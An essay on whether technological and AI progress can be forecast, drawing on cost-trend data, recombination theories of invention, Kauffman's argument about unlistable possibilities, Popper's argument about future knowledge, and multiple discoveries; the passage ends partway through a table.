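# Can Combinatorial Innovation Be Forecast Well Enough to Plan for Advanced AI?

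## What is being forecast, and for what purpose

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to make, when they will be able to make it and what it will cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, have cost records for 53 technologies, and many of those costs have fallen by a fairly steady percentage each year. An invention is something nobody had before, so they admit that forecasting innovation "might seem to be an oxymoron". A watt of solar panel capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, and since 1980 the price has dropped by roughly 10% a year. In a better-known case, Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a computer chip would double every two years, and for decades it more or less did.

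Not every technology behaves like this. After inflation, coal cost about the same in 2015 as in 1890, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive over the decades when solar panels became cheap. Still, enough technologies follow steady trends to raise the question of how the results of invention can be regular if the inventions themselves come as surprises. This matters for artificial intelligence because governments and companies have to choose precautions against systems that nobody has built yet.

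### New technologies from old ones

The main theory behind the doubt about forecasting is recombination, the idea that people make new technologies by joining or adapting existing ones. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave an early version in *The Theory Of Economic Development*. In *Schumpeter's New Combinations*, Kurz (2012) dates the book's first publication to 1911 and traces its central phrase to Marx. "To produce means to combine materials and forces within our reach," Schumpeter wrote, so to produce something different is to combine them differently. His "new combinations" included new goods, production methods, markets, sources of supply and ways of organising an industry. He used the term only for discontinuous changes, pointing out that adding any number of mail coaches would not produce a railway.

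The change from coaches to trains illustrates the forecasting problem. Even the best statistics on coaches would not have predicted the railway, but a single record of travel times between towns can cover both coaches and trains.

Schumpeter was thinking about firms more than machines. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built the idea into a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from crossing old ones, as an agricultural station crosses plant varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on this family of models, retells Weitzman's example of Edison, who tried thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before one worked as a filament. The finished bulb then became a part for other things, such as desk lamps and headlights. In the essay's calculation, 100 ideas make 4,950 possible pairs. If one pair in a hundred is useful, the next round starts with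 149 ideas and 11,026 pairs. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to work through the many possible ones.

The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, follows a single part through several decades. In the early 1900s Lee de Forest put a third electrode into a vacuum tube, hoping to amplify weak radio signals, but it didn't work. In 1911 and 1912 he and several other engineers combined this tube, the triode, with standard circuit components and got a working amplifier. A slightly different arrangement gave an oscillator, which produces pure radio waves and made modern transmitters possible. In another circuit the triode acted as a switch, and engineers wired such switches into the logic circuits of early computers.

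Arthur holds that every technology has this kind of ancestry. The obvious objection is penicillin, since Fleming found a mould and didn't assemble anything. Arthur replies that the mould became a treatment only through existing processes for isolating, purifying and producing the active substance. That is fair, but he also concedes that which ancestors count as important is partly a matter of taste, and when ancestry is defined this loosely, it is hard to think of an invention that would count against the theory. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) offers a firmer test. It models innovation as a process in which combinations of components can become components themselves, compares the model's predictions with historical data from three domains, and finds that the technologies there came from new combinations of existing ones rather than from scratch.

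Even if the theory is right about where inventions come from, it does not predict which ones will come. Arthur writes in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that all future technologies will derive from present ones "though we cannot say exactly how". A computer experiment in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) illustrates the difficulty. The program started from one simple logic gate, wired existing circuits together at random, and kept any result that did better at one of a fixed list of tasks. Different runs invented circuits in different orders, and no single run produced all of the most complex ones. This happened even though the experimenters started with a complete list of useful functions, which nobody forecasting real technology has.

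Recombination is easy to see in AI. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for machine translation. Most of its parts were a few years old:

- The overall plan dates from 2014: an encoder turns the input sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the output one piece at a time.
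- Attention, also from 2014, is a calculation that gives each word a weight for its relevance to the word in hand.
- Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back to the output, came from image recognition.
- Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, dates from 2016.

Vaswani and colleagues added some adaptations to these. They rescaled a known form of attention and ran eight copies of it in parallel. Their boldest step was to build the transformer without recurrence, which translation networks at the time relied on to work through a sentence one position after another.

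A well-read researcher in 2016 could have listed nearly all of these parts. A few earlier networks had even used attention without recurrence, which hinted at the missing one. The hard part was picking this combination out of all the others and guessing that it would win.

### Four kinds of forecast

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent disputes over AI's future are fundamentally about how technology changes, not about the technology itself. That seems only partly right, because some forecasters disagree simply because they are answering different questions.

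Two people can agree on how technology changes and still misunderstand each other because one is forecasting a date and the other a price. So four kinds of forecast need separate names.

A *next-invention forecast* names what people will build. In 2016, that would have meant predicting that a network without recurrence would soon take over translation. Today it might mean describing the design that will replace the transformer. Treating invention as recombination makes the task definite, because the question becomes which existing elements will combine next. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, where they look for the first time two classification codes appear together on a patent. Anyone can check such a forecast, but the codes are coarse, and an important invention can fall entirely within one of them.

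A *milestone forecast* gives a date for a named event, or a probability that it will happen by some date. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts a "Singularity", a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini describe an earlier forecast from 1909, when the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That year has passed, but it is not obvious what observation would have shown whether he was right. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, have a milder form of this problem. Two forecasters can give dates far apart simply because they mean different events.

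The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought a milestone could be dated without knowing the inventions that lead to it. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 he was surer that the Singularity would come than of the technical route to it. He thought nobody could yet predict that route and that it did not matter. Kurzweil gives a reason such forecasts could work, which is that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a successor takes over, so the overall curve keeps rising. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more careful. He names two conditions, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible at all, and thinks both are likely but not guaranteed.

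A *trend forecast* is a prediction of how a measured quantity will change. The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which assumes the quantity will keep changing at its past rate. For AI, the quantity might be the best score on a translation test, or the computation needed to reach a given score. On one standard English-to-German test, the best earlier result that Vaswani and colleagues list was 26.36 points. Their large transformer scored 28.4, and their smaller one scored 27.3 with less than a twentieth of the training computation used for that earlier result. Someone extrapolating the score would have needed to know how fast scores had been rising, and whether the rise was steady enough to extrapolate, but not what a transformer was. Farmer and Lafond's method also uses no information about the particular causes of change in each technology.

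A forecast has to specify exactly what quantity it predicts. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) covers only the panel, not installation or the cost of solar electricity over a plant's life. According to International Renewable Energy Agency figures in TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, that electricity cost has fallen 89% since 2010 but stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025. A trend forecast can also depend on an assumption. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) contrasts Moore's law, which gives a cost for a date, with experience curves, which give one only if we assume how fast production will grow.

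A *use forecast* covers what people will do with the result. Vaswani and colleagues tried their translation network, the transformer, on one other task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They did not mention chatbots, programming assistants or forecasting inventions, though Fenoaltea and colleagues now use a transformer to forecast inventions. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls such possibilities unprestatable, meaning that nobody can list them in advance, even as unlikely ones.

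People planning for advanced AI mostly want milestone and use forecasts, but the steady trends in past data directly support only trend forecasts. Predicting a milestone or use from a trend requires a further assumption, such as that a certain test score brings a certain ability in real work. That assumption can be wrong even if the trend continues exactly as forecast.

### Stating a forecast and checking it

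A *probability forecast* states how likely an outcome is. Farmer and Lafond used the record of many technologies to estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They prefer this form to a single number because planners need to know how likely the bad cases are, and because a single number can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take the number too seriously.

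One outcome can't show whether a 5% forecast was good. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should occur. Forecasting skill requires more than calibration. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day may be well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

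To avoid waiting decades for outcomes, researchers also use a *hindcast*. They pick a past year, make a forecast using only data up to that year, and compare it with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this across their 53 technologies. A hindcast is a harder test than drawing a line through the complete record, because a line fitted to data that include the outcome will nearly always look good.

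For AI, the measured quantity is often a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The translation scores above, for example, use a rule called BLEU, which measures how much a system's wording overlaps with human translations. Researchers can use a benchmark to compare systems built years apart, but they need separate evidence, such as the grammar experiment, to tell whether the ability carries over to other work.

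Whether a forecast is accurate enough depends on the decision it informs. A predicted date that could be off by five years may be accurate enough for planning a research programme but useless for deciding whether to release a system next month.

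## The argument that new uses cannot be listed in advance

Kauffman calls some uses unprestatable, meaning that nobody can list them in advance. This differs from rolling a die, where we don't know which face will come up but know the six possibilities. If he is right, better data would not help with some use forecasts, because nobody can collect data on an outcome they haven't thought of.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, give the fullest version of the argument. Their subject is biological evolution, though they think the conclusion also holds for the economy and for culture. The argument goes roughly like this:

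1. Physicists can state everything a system might do before they work out what it will do.
2. Evolution keeps adding to what is possible, in ways nobody can state beforehand.
3. The possible uses of any part of an organism are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no procedure can list them.
4. Without a list, nobody can write equations for what evolution will do next or assign probabilities to it.

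Longo and colleagues conclude that no law "entails" the evolution of life. A law entails an outcome, in their sense, if anyone who knows the law and the starting conditions can deduce the outcome, as with Newton's laws and the path of a ball. They accept that physics can explain how an existing heart works, but deny that anyone could have deduced that hearts would evolve.

### What physicists know beforehand

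*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (Kauffman, 2013) uses the example of seven balls on a billiard table. Each ball has a position and a momentum, and the edges of the table limit where it can go. Physicists call the set of all possible combinations of positions and momenta the *phase space*, and Newton's equations determine one path through it.

Prediction can fail even in a known phase space. When three bodies attract one another by gravity, a tiny error in the starting positions can grow until the forecast is useless. But the bodies never acquire properties missing from the equations. Longo and colleagues point out that even when the number of particles in a system varies, physicists know what kinds can appear, and a new electron is just like the old ones.

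But animals also consist of particles, so it seems that every organ that evolves must be one of the arrangements physics always allowed, in which case the space of possibilities never changed.

Longo and colleagues have two answers, the first of which is about size. They calculate that the universe could not make every possible protein 200 amino acids long even in 10^39 times its present age, so most complex things will never exist, and which ones do exist depends on history. This is true, but it does little to show that the possibilities can't be listed in advance. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20^200 (about 10^260) proteins of that length. A short computer program could start printing them in order, so the list is well defined even though it is far too long to finish.

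Their better answer is about function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. A complete description of its atoms would include both effects, but biologists call only the pumping its function, because pumping helps keep the animal alive. A list of every arrangement of atoms would not identify which ones are hearts, so the argument depends on whether anyone can list uses.

### The swim bladder

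Many fish have a swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets them hover at one depth. Longo and colleagues trace it to the lungs of early fish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that turned out to be useful for controlling buoyancy. Biologists call a feature a *preadaptation* if it has an effect that makes no difference to survival at the time but becomes useful in new circumstances.

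The swim bladder also created a new place to live. A worm or bacterium might evolve to live only in swim bladders. Natural selection favoured the bladder because it helped fish to float, not because it provided a home for worms. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm but does not cause it.

Kauffman's name for what is within reach at a given moment is the *adjacent possible*, everything one could make in a single step from what exists now. Kauffman (2009), in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind*, explains it with a beaker containing 1,000 kinds of chemical. Let them react for one step, and any new kinds of molecule that form are the adjacent possible of the original thousand. Likewise, swim bladders were in the adjacent possible once there were fish with lungs, but not when all life was single-celled. (Later work turned the idea into an equation for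 the growth of technology.)

A chemist can specify a definite set of molecules by fixing the reaction conditions and how long a molecule must last to count, then run the reaction to see what is in the set. Nobody can do this for organs. Longo and colleagues ask whether we could name every preadaptation that might arise in humans alone over the next three million years. Kauffman has asked thousands of people a similar question, and by his account they all say no.

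That agreement doesn't prove the claim, but the reasons behind it are sensible. We can't name all the environments in which humans might live, and we don't know which features would matter in them. Even if someone gave us a list, we couldn't tell whether it was complete.

These reasons show that we can't have a complete list, but they don't show that any particular item was unforeseeable. Kauffman's own example is the television remote control. In the 1980s North America had plenty of television stations, sets and people who didn't want to get off the couch, and he says an inventor could reasonably have hoped to make money from a remote. *Unprestatable* therefore describes the whole set of possibilities and need not apply to each member. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024), which develops Kauffman's idea for economics, describes the adjacent possible as unrealised "but-imaginable".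 "We cannot think of everything" is a much weaker claim than "nobody could have thought of this", and the two are easily confused in discussions of the adjacent possible.

### The screwdriver

In his best-known argument about lists, Kauffman asks for all the uses of a screwdriver. You can drive a screw with it, open a can of paint, wedge a door or stab someone. You can tie it to a stick and spear fish, or rent the spear to the locals for 5% of the catch. He points out that the number of uses is indefinite and that uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. He concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, and that in general none can search for a new one.

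As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. English sentences are also unlimited in number and have no natural order of importance, yet a simple program can list them all by printing every string of one character, then every string of two, and so on. That list includes every use that anyone will ever describe in English. An algorithm for listing things needs only a rule, however artificial, that eventually reaches each of them.

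Longo and colleagues have the partial reply that new functions may need new words, or new meanings for old ones. A screwdriver can serve as an antenna for a short-wave radio. The sentence describing this use would have been on the list in 1850, but nobody could have understood it. A clumsy description in old words, such as "a metal rod for catching signals sent through the air", can often get around this problem. But a reader in 1850 would have had no reason to pick that description out from the endless nonsense around it.

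The screwdriver argument shows only that nobody has a procedure for picking out the real uses in advance. In practice, that is nearly as bad for a forecaster as having no list. Kauffman's further claim, that no procedure can search for a new use, is true only if the procedure has to guarantee success. Evolution regularly finds new uses by trial and error. Arthur and Polak's circuit-building program also found them this way, although they had specified the functions it should look for.

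Anyone can list every pair that a set of components can form. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, such a list would not be enough to anticipate future goods, because a new good can exploit a feature of an old one that nobody had cared about. For example, a list that pairs a screwdriver with a radio does not show that the screwdriver could serve as an antenna.

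### Graphics chips

Graphics chips are a similar case in technology. Companies such as Nvidia developed them to draw video games. Drawing a scene quickly requires doing the same arithmetic on many points at once, so the chips had many small calculating units working side by side. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple arithmetic on large tables of numbers. Some researchers tried graphics chips for this during the 2000s, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train the network that won a major image-recognition contest.

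This matches the swim bladder quite closely. The chips' usefulness for neural networks was irrelevant to gamers. Once researchers discovered this use, it opened up new niches, including software for training networks on graphics chips and, later, chips designed for neural networks.

It is less clear that the new use could not have been listed in advance. Neural networks were decades old when these chips appeared, and researchers knew what arithmetic the networks needed. An engineer in 1999 listing jobs with many identical calculations could have included neural networks, probably next to weather simulation and code-breaking, but would have lacked a good reason to put them at the top. The graphics chip is therefore more like the transformer, whose parts were nearly all known in advance, than like the screwdriver in 1850. Many surprises that people attribute to unlistable possibilities may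 likewise be things that someone could have listed without noticing their importance.

### From organisms to markets

Economists often model an economy as a set of prices and quantities that change according to equations. In *Economics for a creative world*, Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2015) object that the set of variables itself keeps changing. They say the mainframe computer, together with the chip, enabled the personal computer but did not cause it. Wide sales of personal computers then enabled word processing, and the chain continued to the web and online sales. An economic model from the mainframe era would have had no variable for online sales, and no amount of data about mainframes would have supplied one.

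People who create an opening often don't realize it. Yusuke Ohki, who had 2,000 books cluttering his apartment, scanned them into an iPad and then started a Japanese company to do the same for other people. Apple probably did not have this use in mind when it designed the iPad.

Other economists had reached similar conclusions by assuming that human creativity produces actions that aren't determined by anything that came before. Koppl and colleagues don't need that assumption. In their account, new possibilities come from the system as a whole, as they do in evolution, even if no individual does anything inexplicable. Their argument therefore applies more widely. *Creative evolution in economics* (Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman, 2024) builds an approach to economic theory around possibilities that nobody can list, and in 2026 Roli, Succi and Kauffman applied the argument to AI systems.

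Markets differ from evolution in one way that helps forecasters. Mutations don't aim at anything, whereas inventors usually try to satisfy wants they already know about, and they often announce what they are working on. This made the television remote foreseeable. The comparison with swim bladders works best for cases like Ohki's, in which someone uses a product for a purpose its makers didn't have in mind.

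Koppl and colleagues also claim less than their philosophical language suggests. They write that their claim, strictly speaking, applies only to models that require a stable phase space. They are criticizing economic models in which a master set of equations describes the whole process, apart from random error. Someone who extrapolates the price of solar panels uses no such equations and does not try to describe the rest of the economy.

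### What decides what is possible?

The philosopher van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, grants Kauffman's premises and asks what else he has to believe. The answer is quite a lot:

- Functions have to be real features of the world, beyond being a convenient way for biologists to talk.
- Wholes have to be able to cause their parts, since Kauffman says hearts exist because organisms need them.
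- Possibilities that nobody has realised have to exist in some sense, waiting in the adjacent possible.

Van der Merwe thinks Kauffman could use existing philosophical work to defend the claim about functions, but sees no good way for him to explain the other two.

For van der Merwe, the main problem is what determines which possibilities are in the adjacent possible, and listing them is a side issue. Fixed natural laws can't determine this, because Kauffman says evolution isn't governed by such laws. Human intuition can't either, because he says we can't know what is possible. But if nothing determines it, there is no more reason to include swim bladders in the adjacent possible than cannibal zombies.

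A forecaster can ignore most of this, because noticing that you can't list unbuilt machines doesn't require a theory about whether they exist. Van der Merwe suspects that a purely empirical version of the theory would disappoint Kauffman's followers, since it wouldn't support his conclusions about creativity and the nature of the universe, but forecasting doesn't need those conclusions.

If something keeps the zombies out of the adjacent possible, a forecaster who knows what it is can rule out whole regions of possibilities without listing what is in them. For example, we can't name every future use of a screwdriver, but we can be confident that none will send a message faster than light.

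### When evolution repeats itself

Biologists have considerable evidence that such constraints matter. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes. The Tasmanian wolf, a marsupial, came to look much like the ordinary wolf. The palaeontologist George McGhee has collected many such cases of *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages arrive at similar forms, and uses them to argue that evolution is more predictable than most biologists suppose.

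In his project description at the KLI, an Austrian research institute, he proposes to study this with *theoretical morphospaces*. A morphospace is a map of the forms that a kind of organism could have, with axes such as how tightly a shell coils. Researchers can draw it before they know which forms exist, then mark the regions that geometry, development or function excludes. Such maps are at least a partial counterexample to the claim that biologists can never state a space of possibilities in advance.

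Longo and colleagues knew about the octopus eye, and they attribute such "non-random" convergence to similar physical and biological constraints. But they deny that it makes prediction possible, because nobody can calculate the chance that two lineages would both evolve a camera eye, as we can for a die landing on the same face twice. They also cite cases without convergence, such as insects breathing through a network of tubes and vertebrates through lungs, although both need oxygen.

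Neither side's examples settle how predictable evolution is. Convergence is easy to spot after it has happened, and a list of repeats leaves out the lineages that faced the same problem and responded differently. Eyes also solve an old problem, since light was there all along. Their repeated evolution gives some reason to expect similar solutions to problems we already know about, but it doesn't help us foresee a use nobody has thought of, such as a swim bladder becoming a place for other organisms to live.

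Prediction works much better where the possibilities are well defined. Pence's *Randomness, Chaos, and the Predictability of Evolution* addresses the puzzle that people describe evolution as random even though geneticists and molecular biologists sometimes predict molecular changes extremely accurately. Kauffman's argument is compatible with these successes because the possible changes to a stretch of DNA can all be listed without knowing what any of them will be good for.

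### Probabilities without a full list

The most important step for forecasting is from saying that we can't list the possibilities to saying that we can't assign them probabilities. Kauffman explains it with coins. If you flip a coin 10,000 times, there are 2^10,000 possible sequences of heads and tails. We know all of them in advance, so we can work out how likely it is that about half the flips come up heads. Or suppose there is treasure behind one of N doors and you have no other information. Laplace would say that the chance of picking the right door is 1/N. For future preadaptations we don't know N, so we can't calculate the chance this way.

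But we can often assign probabilities to groups of outcomes without knowing what is in them. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without listing every way a fire can start. Each house either burns down or doesn't, so the probabilities of those two outcomes add up to one. Similarly, someone in 1999 who had never heard of neural networks could have given a probability that graphics chips would have an important use outside graphics by 2020.

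Koppl and colleagues concede this point almost in passing. In a comment also titled *Economics for a creative world*, Pelikan (2015) had objected, among other things, that their article neglected causes that only make their effects more likely. They replied that reasoning about such causes still requires a list of possibilities, and that nobody can generally define probabilities in a creative economy "unless possible events are described only in very general terms". This exception is large, because a price in a given year or the best score on a test describes an economy only in very general terms.

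It is harder to find a basis for the probabilities. A die has six faces of the same shape, which gives us a reason to treat them as equally likely. The insurer relies on past fires, which works as long as unlisted causes keep producing fires at about the same rate. It can fail when something new comes along, such as cheap lithium batteries. The insurer can still give a probability without listing every cause, but unlisted causes can make a probability based on past records wrong. How often that happens is an empirical question, so we can't settle it by reasoning about the uses of a screwdriver.

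General descriptions can also be too vague to plan with. A forecast in 1999 that somebody would find an important new use for graphics chips would have been safe, but a government could not have learned anything about artificial intelligence from it.

### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Researchers often call evolution and technology *open-ended*, meaning they keep producing new kinds of things without settling into a fixed set. Two quite different definitions make this idea precise, and they have different consequences for forecasting.

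One follows Kauffman. In *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, a process is open-ended if an observer keeps facing possibilities that were not there before. If $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the set of things possible at time $t$, then

$$\mathcal{P}_{t+1} \setminus \mathcal{P}_t \neq \emptyset,$$

which means that at least one thing is possible at the next step that was not possible at this one. Growth alone doesn't make the new possibilities unlistable. If each step simply added the next whole number to the set, we would know exactly what was coming. Kauffman's stronger claim is that nobody can write down the additions beforehand.

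The other definition comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They are researchers at Google DeepMind who want to build open-ended AI systems, and they define the term by how well an observer can predict what a system produces. Suppose the observer has seen everything the system made up to time $t$ and predicts what it will make at a later time $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the size of the error. The system's output is *novel* if

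$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, whatever the observer knows now, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict. The output is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction of any given future item. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

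Hughes and colleagues use two examples of television static, neither of them open-ended, to show why their definition of open-endedness needs both conditions. In the first, an observer can learn the statistics of the static but then has nothing new to learn. In the second, someone keeps switching to a channel with a different, arbitrary kind of static, so the observer always sees something new, but earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

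Whether something is new and learnable also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be new to a mouse, but the mouse can't learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand the designs but might not find them new.

By this definition, a system can be open-ended even if all its possibilities can be listed in advance. One of the paper's examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Go has a fixed board and fixed rules, so its legal positions can be listed, just as the sequences of coin flips can. Yet during training AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, and players who studied its games got better at playing against it. Another example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off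 after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

If technology is open-ended in their sense, forecasters should expect their forecasts to be less accurate further ahead, and their forecast for any given year to improve as that year approaches. This is more encouraging than Kauffman's result, but it follows from the definition, so we still have to check whether technology is learnable in this way.

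Hughes and colleagues also let the observer choose how to measure error, so two people can watch the same industry and reasonably disagree about whether it is open-ended. Someone predicting the design of next decade's solar panels may find the industry full of surprises, while someone predicting only their price finds it fairly regular.

### Which forecasts the argument covers

Kauffman argues against *use forecasts*, and his argument largely succeeds there. If it is sound, nobody can list everything people will do with a new technology, or divide the probability among specific uses without leaving a share for "something else". Forecasters can still name some uses correctly and estimate how likely a broad class of uses is to appear.

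The argument applies to *next-invention forecasts* that describe an invention by its purpose, such as "a device for receiving radio signals", but not to those that describe it by its components. The pairs of patent codes that Fenoaltea and colleagues try to predict, for example, form a finite list that anyone can write down. The difficulty is predicting which pairs will appear.

Whether the argument applies to a *milestone forecast* depends on the forecast's wording. The argument gives no reason why we can't assign a probability to an event that someone has already named, such as "an AI system proves this theorem by 2030", however surprising the route to the proof turns out to be. But many milestones for advanced AI refer to every task that people do, or to every economically valuable one. If new technologies keep creating new tasks, nobody can list all of those tasks in advance, and two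 forecasters who agree on the wording in 2026 may disagree about what it covers in 2036.

The argument does not directly apply to *trend forecasts*, because they predict measured capabilities rather than uses. Engineers could forecast how many calculations a graphics chip would do per second without knowing what anyone would calculate, and the possible scores on a benchmark are known in advance, like the faces of a die. But even a perfect forecast of chip speeds would not have revealed that people would use the chips to train neural networks.

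Unlisted uses can still affect a trend indirectly. A new use brings in buyers, money and engineers, which can change how fast a product improves or how much it costs. The argument is no guide to how large these effects are, so the only way to find out is to look at how past trends behaved while people were finding new uses for the products.

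## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Kauffman's case depends on examples from biology and from the odd uses people find for things. The philosopher Karl Popper had a shorter argument that needs neither. It appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book against the belief that social scientists can discover the patterns of history and use them to foretell what comes next. An essay on the book, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, recounts that Popper had the main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. By 1957 he believed he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". In outline:

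1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Marxism was one of Popper's main targets. Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx described tendencies rather than certainties. That may be a fair defense of Marx, but the argument still applies to anyone who claims to know where history is going.

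The argument rests mostly on step 2. Popper reasoned that if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will first know tomorrow. If a physicist already has good grounds for an equation she expects to discover next year, she has already made the discovery, and next year's work will only confirm it. Popper also applied this reasoning to machines. A computer predicting its own future results has to do the work that produces them, so its answer comes too late to count as a prediction. He thought the same was true of a society of scientists predicting one another.

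### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody else is going to invent it.

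MacIntyre had a political purpose in *After Virtue*, which attacks managers and officials who justify their authority by claiming they can predict what people will do. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces MacIntyre's long critique of the human sciences to an anti-elitist humanism that began in the early British New Left.

The story is so persuasive because the idea of a wheel is a large part of the invention. This wasn't true of Edison's light bulb, since people could describe a glowing filament in a glass bulb long before anyone had a material that would last. The Stone Age forecaster could also have made a real prediction without inventing the wheel, by describing its purpose as letting one person move a load that now takes ten.

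### How this differs from having no list

Popper's argument would hold even if Kauffman were wrong and every possibility could be listed. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can list every possible proof and check each one. If a theorem has a proof, the computer will eventually find it, though there is no general way to calculate how long that will take. But anyone who can identify a proof that works today has already proved the theorem, so the proof is no longer future knowledge.

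Popper's limit also depends on who is predicting. A laboratory that keeps a result secret can predict in full detail what everyone else will learn when it publishes. Popper avoids this exception by applying his argument to society as a whole, including such laboratories. Kauffman's claim has no such exception, because he thinks nobody has the list of possibilities.

### What the argument allows

A patient waiting for a biopsy result can't know it before the laboratory does, but she knows that by Friday her doctor will be able to say whether the lump is cancer. She is predicting the growth of knowledge without paradox. So step 2 is true if it means that nobody can state a discovery's content in advance, but false if it means that nobody can predict anything about discoveries. Popper accepted some of this, writing that his argument was compatible with many social predictions, such as those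 economists use to test their theories.

At least three kinds of forecast survive, and people have made all of them.

One can forecast that somebody will solve a problem without knowing how they will do it. In January 2025 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote, in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), that AI systems ought in the "near future" to verify well-written proofs by translating them into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same. Fortnow's forecast looks good, although he had in mind routine help for journal referees, which isn't quite the same thing.

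One can also forecast roughly when an advance will happen. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and they were wrong by about thirty years. Popper's argument allows such forecasts, but it doesn't make them reliable.

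The third kind is about how well a device will perform. In 1965, when an advanced chip had around 60 components, Moore suggested that a chip might hold 65,000 by 1975. The densest chips of 1975 came within about a factor of two of that number.

Forecasts like these also weaken step 3. A health minister who knows that a cure for a disease will arrive by 2035 can plan hospital beds without knowing the drug's formula. In other cases the planner needs to know what the discovery will be. A government that expects somebody to break its cipher can start replacing the cipher, but can't be sure that the replacement will survive an attack nobody has thought of.

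### Discoveries made more than once

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If this happens often, discoveries may depend less on individual insight than the wheel story suggests, and perhaps they are easier to predict. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Their explanation was roughly that new inventions combine existing ones. They suggested that once a society has boats and steam engines, the steamboat is bound to follow.

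The sociologist Robert Merton, who had examined 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber, went further in 1961 and argued that all discoveries are multiples in principle. He said that those with a single discoverer often look that way only because other people dropped their work when they saw the first publication. This surely happens, but the theory is hard to test because Merton can count a lone discovery as an interrupted multiple. It is also unclear what counts as the same discovery. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen people credited with discovering the conservation of energy and concluded that they had not all said the same thing.

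Derek de Solla Price, another historian of science, showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone would produce many multiples. Imagine 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. The probability that exactly $k$ hands reach a given apple is about

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-1}}{k!},$$

so about 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two and 61 get three. The table compares this pattern with Merton's cases, scaled so that the number of pairs agrees.

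| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 60 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

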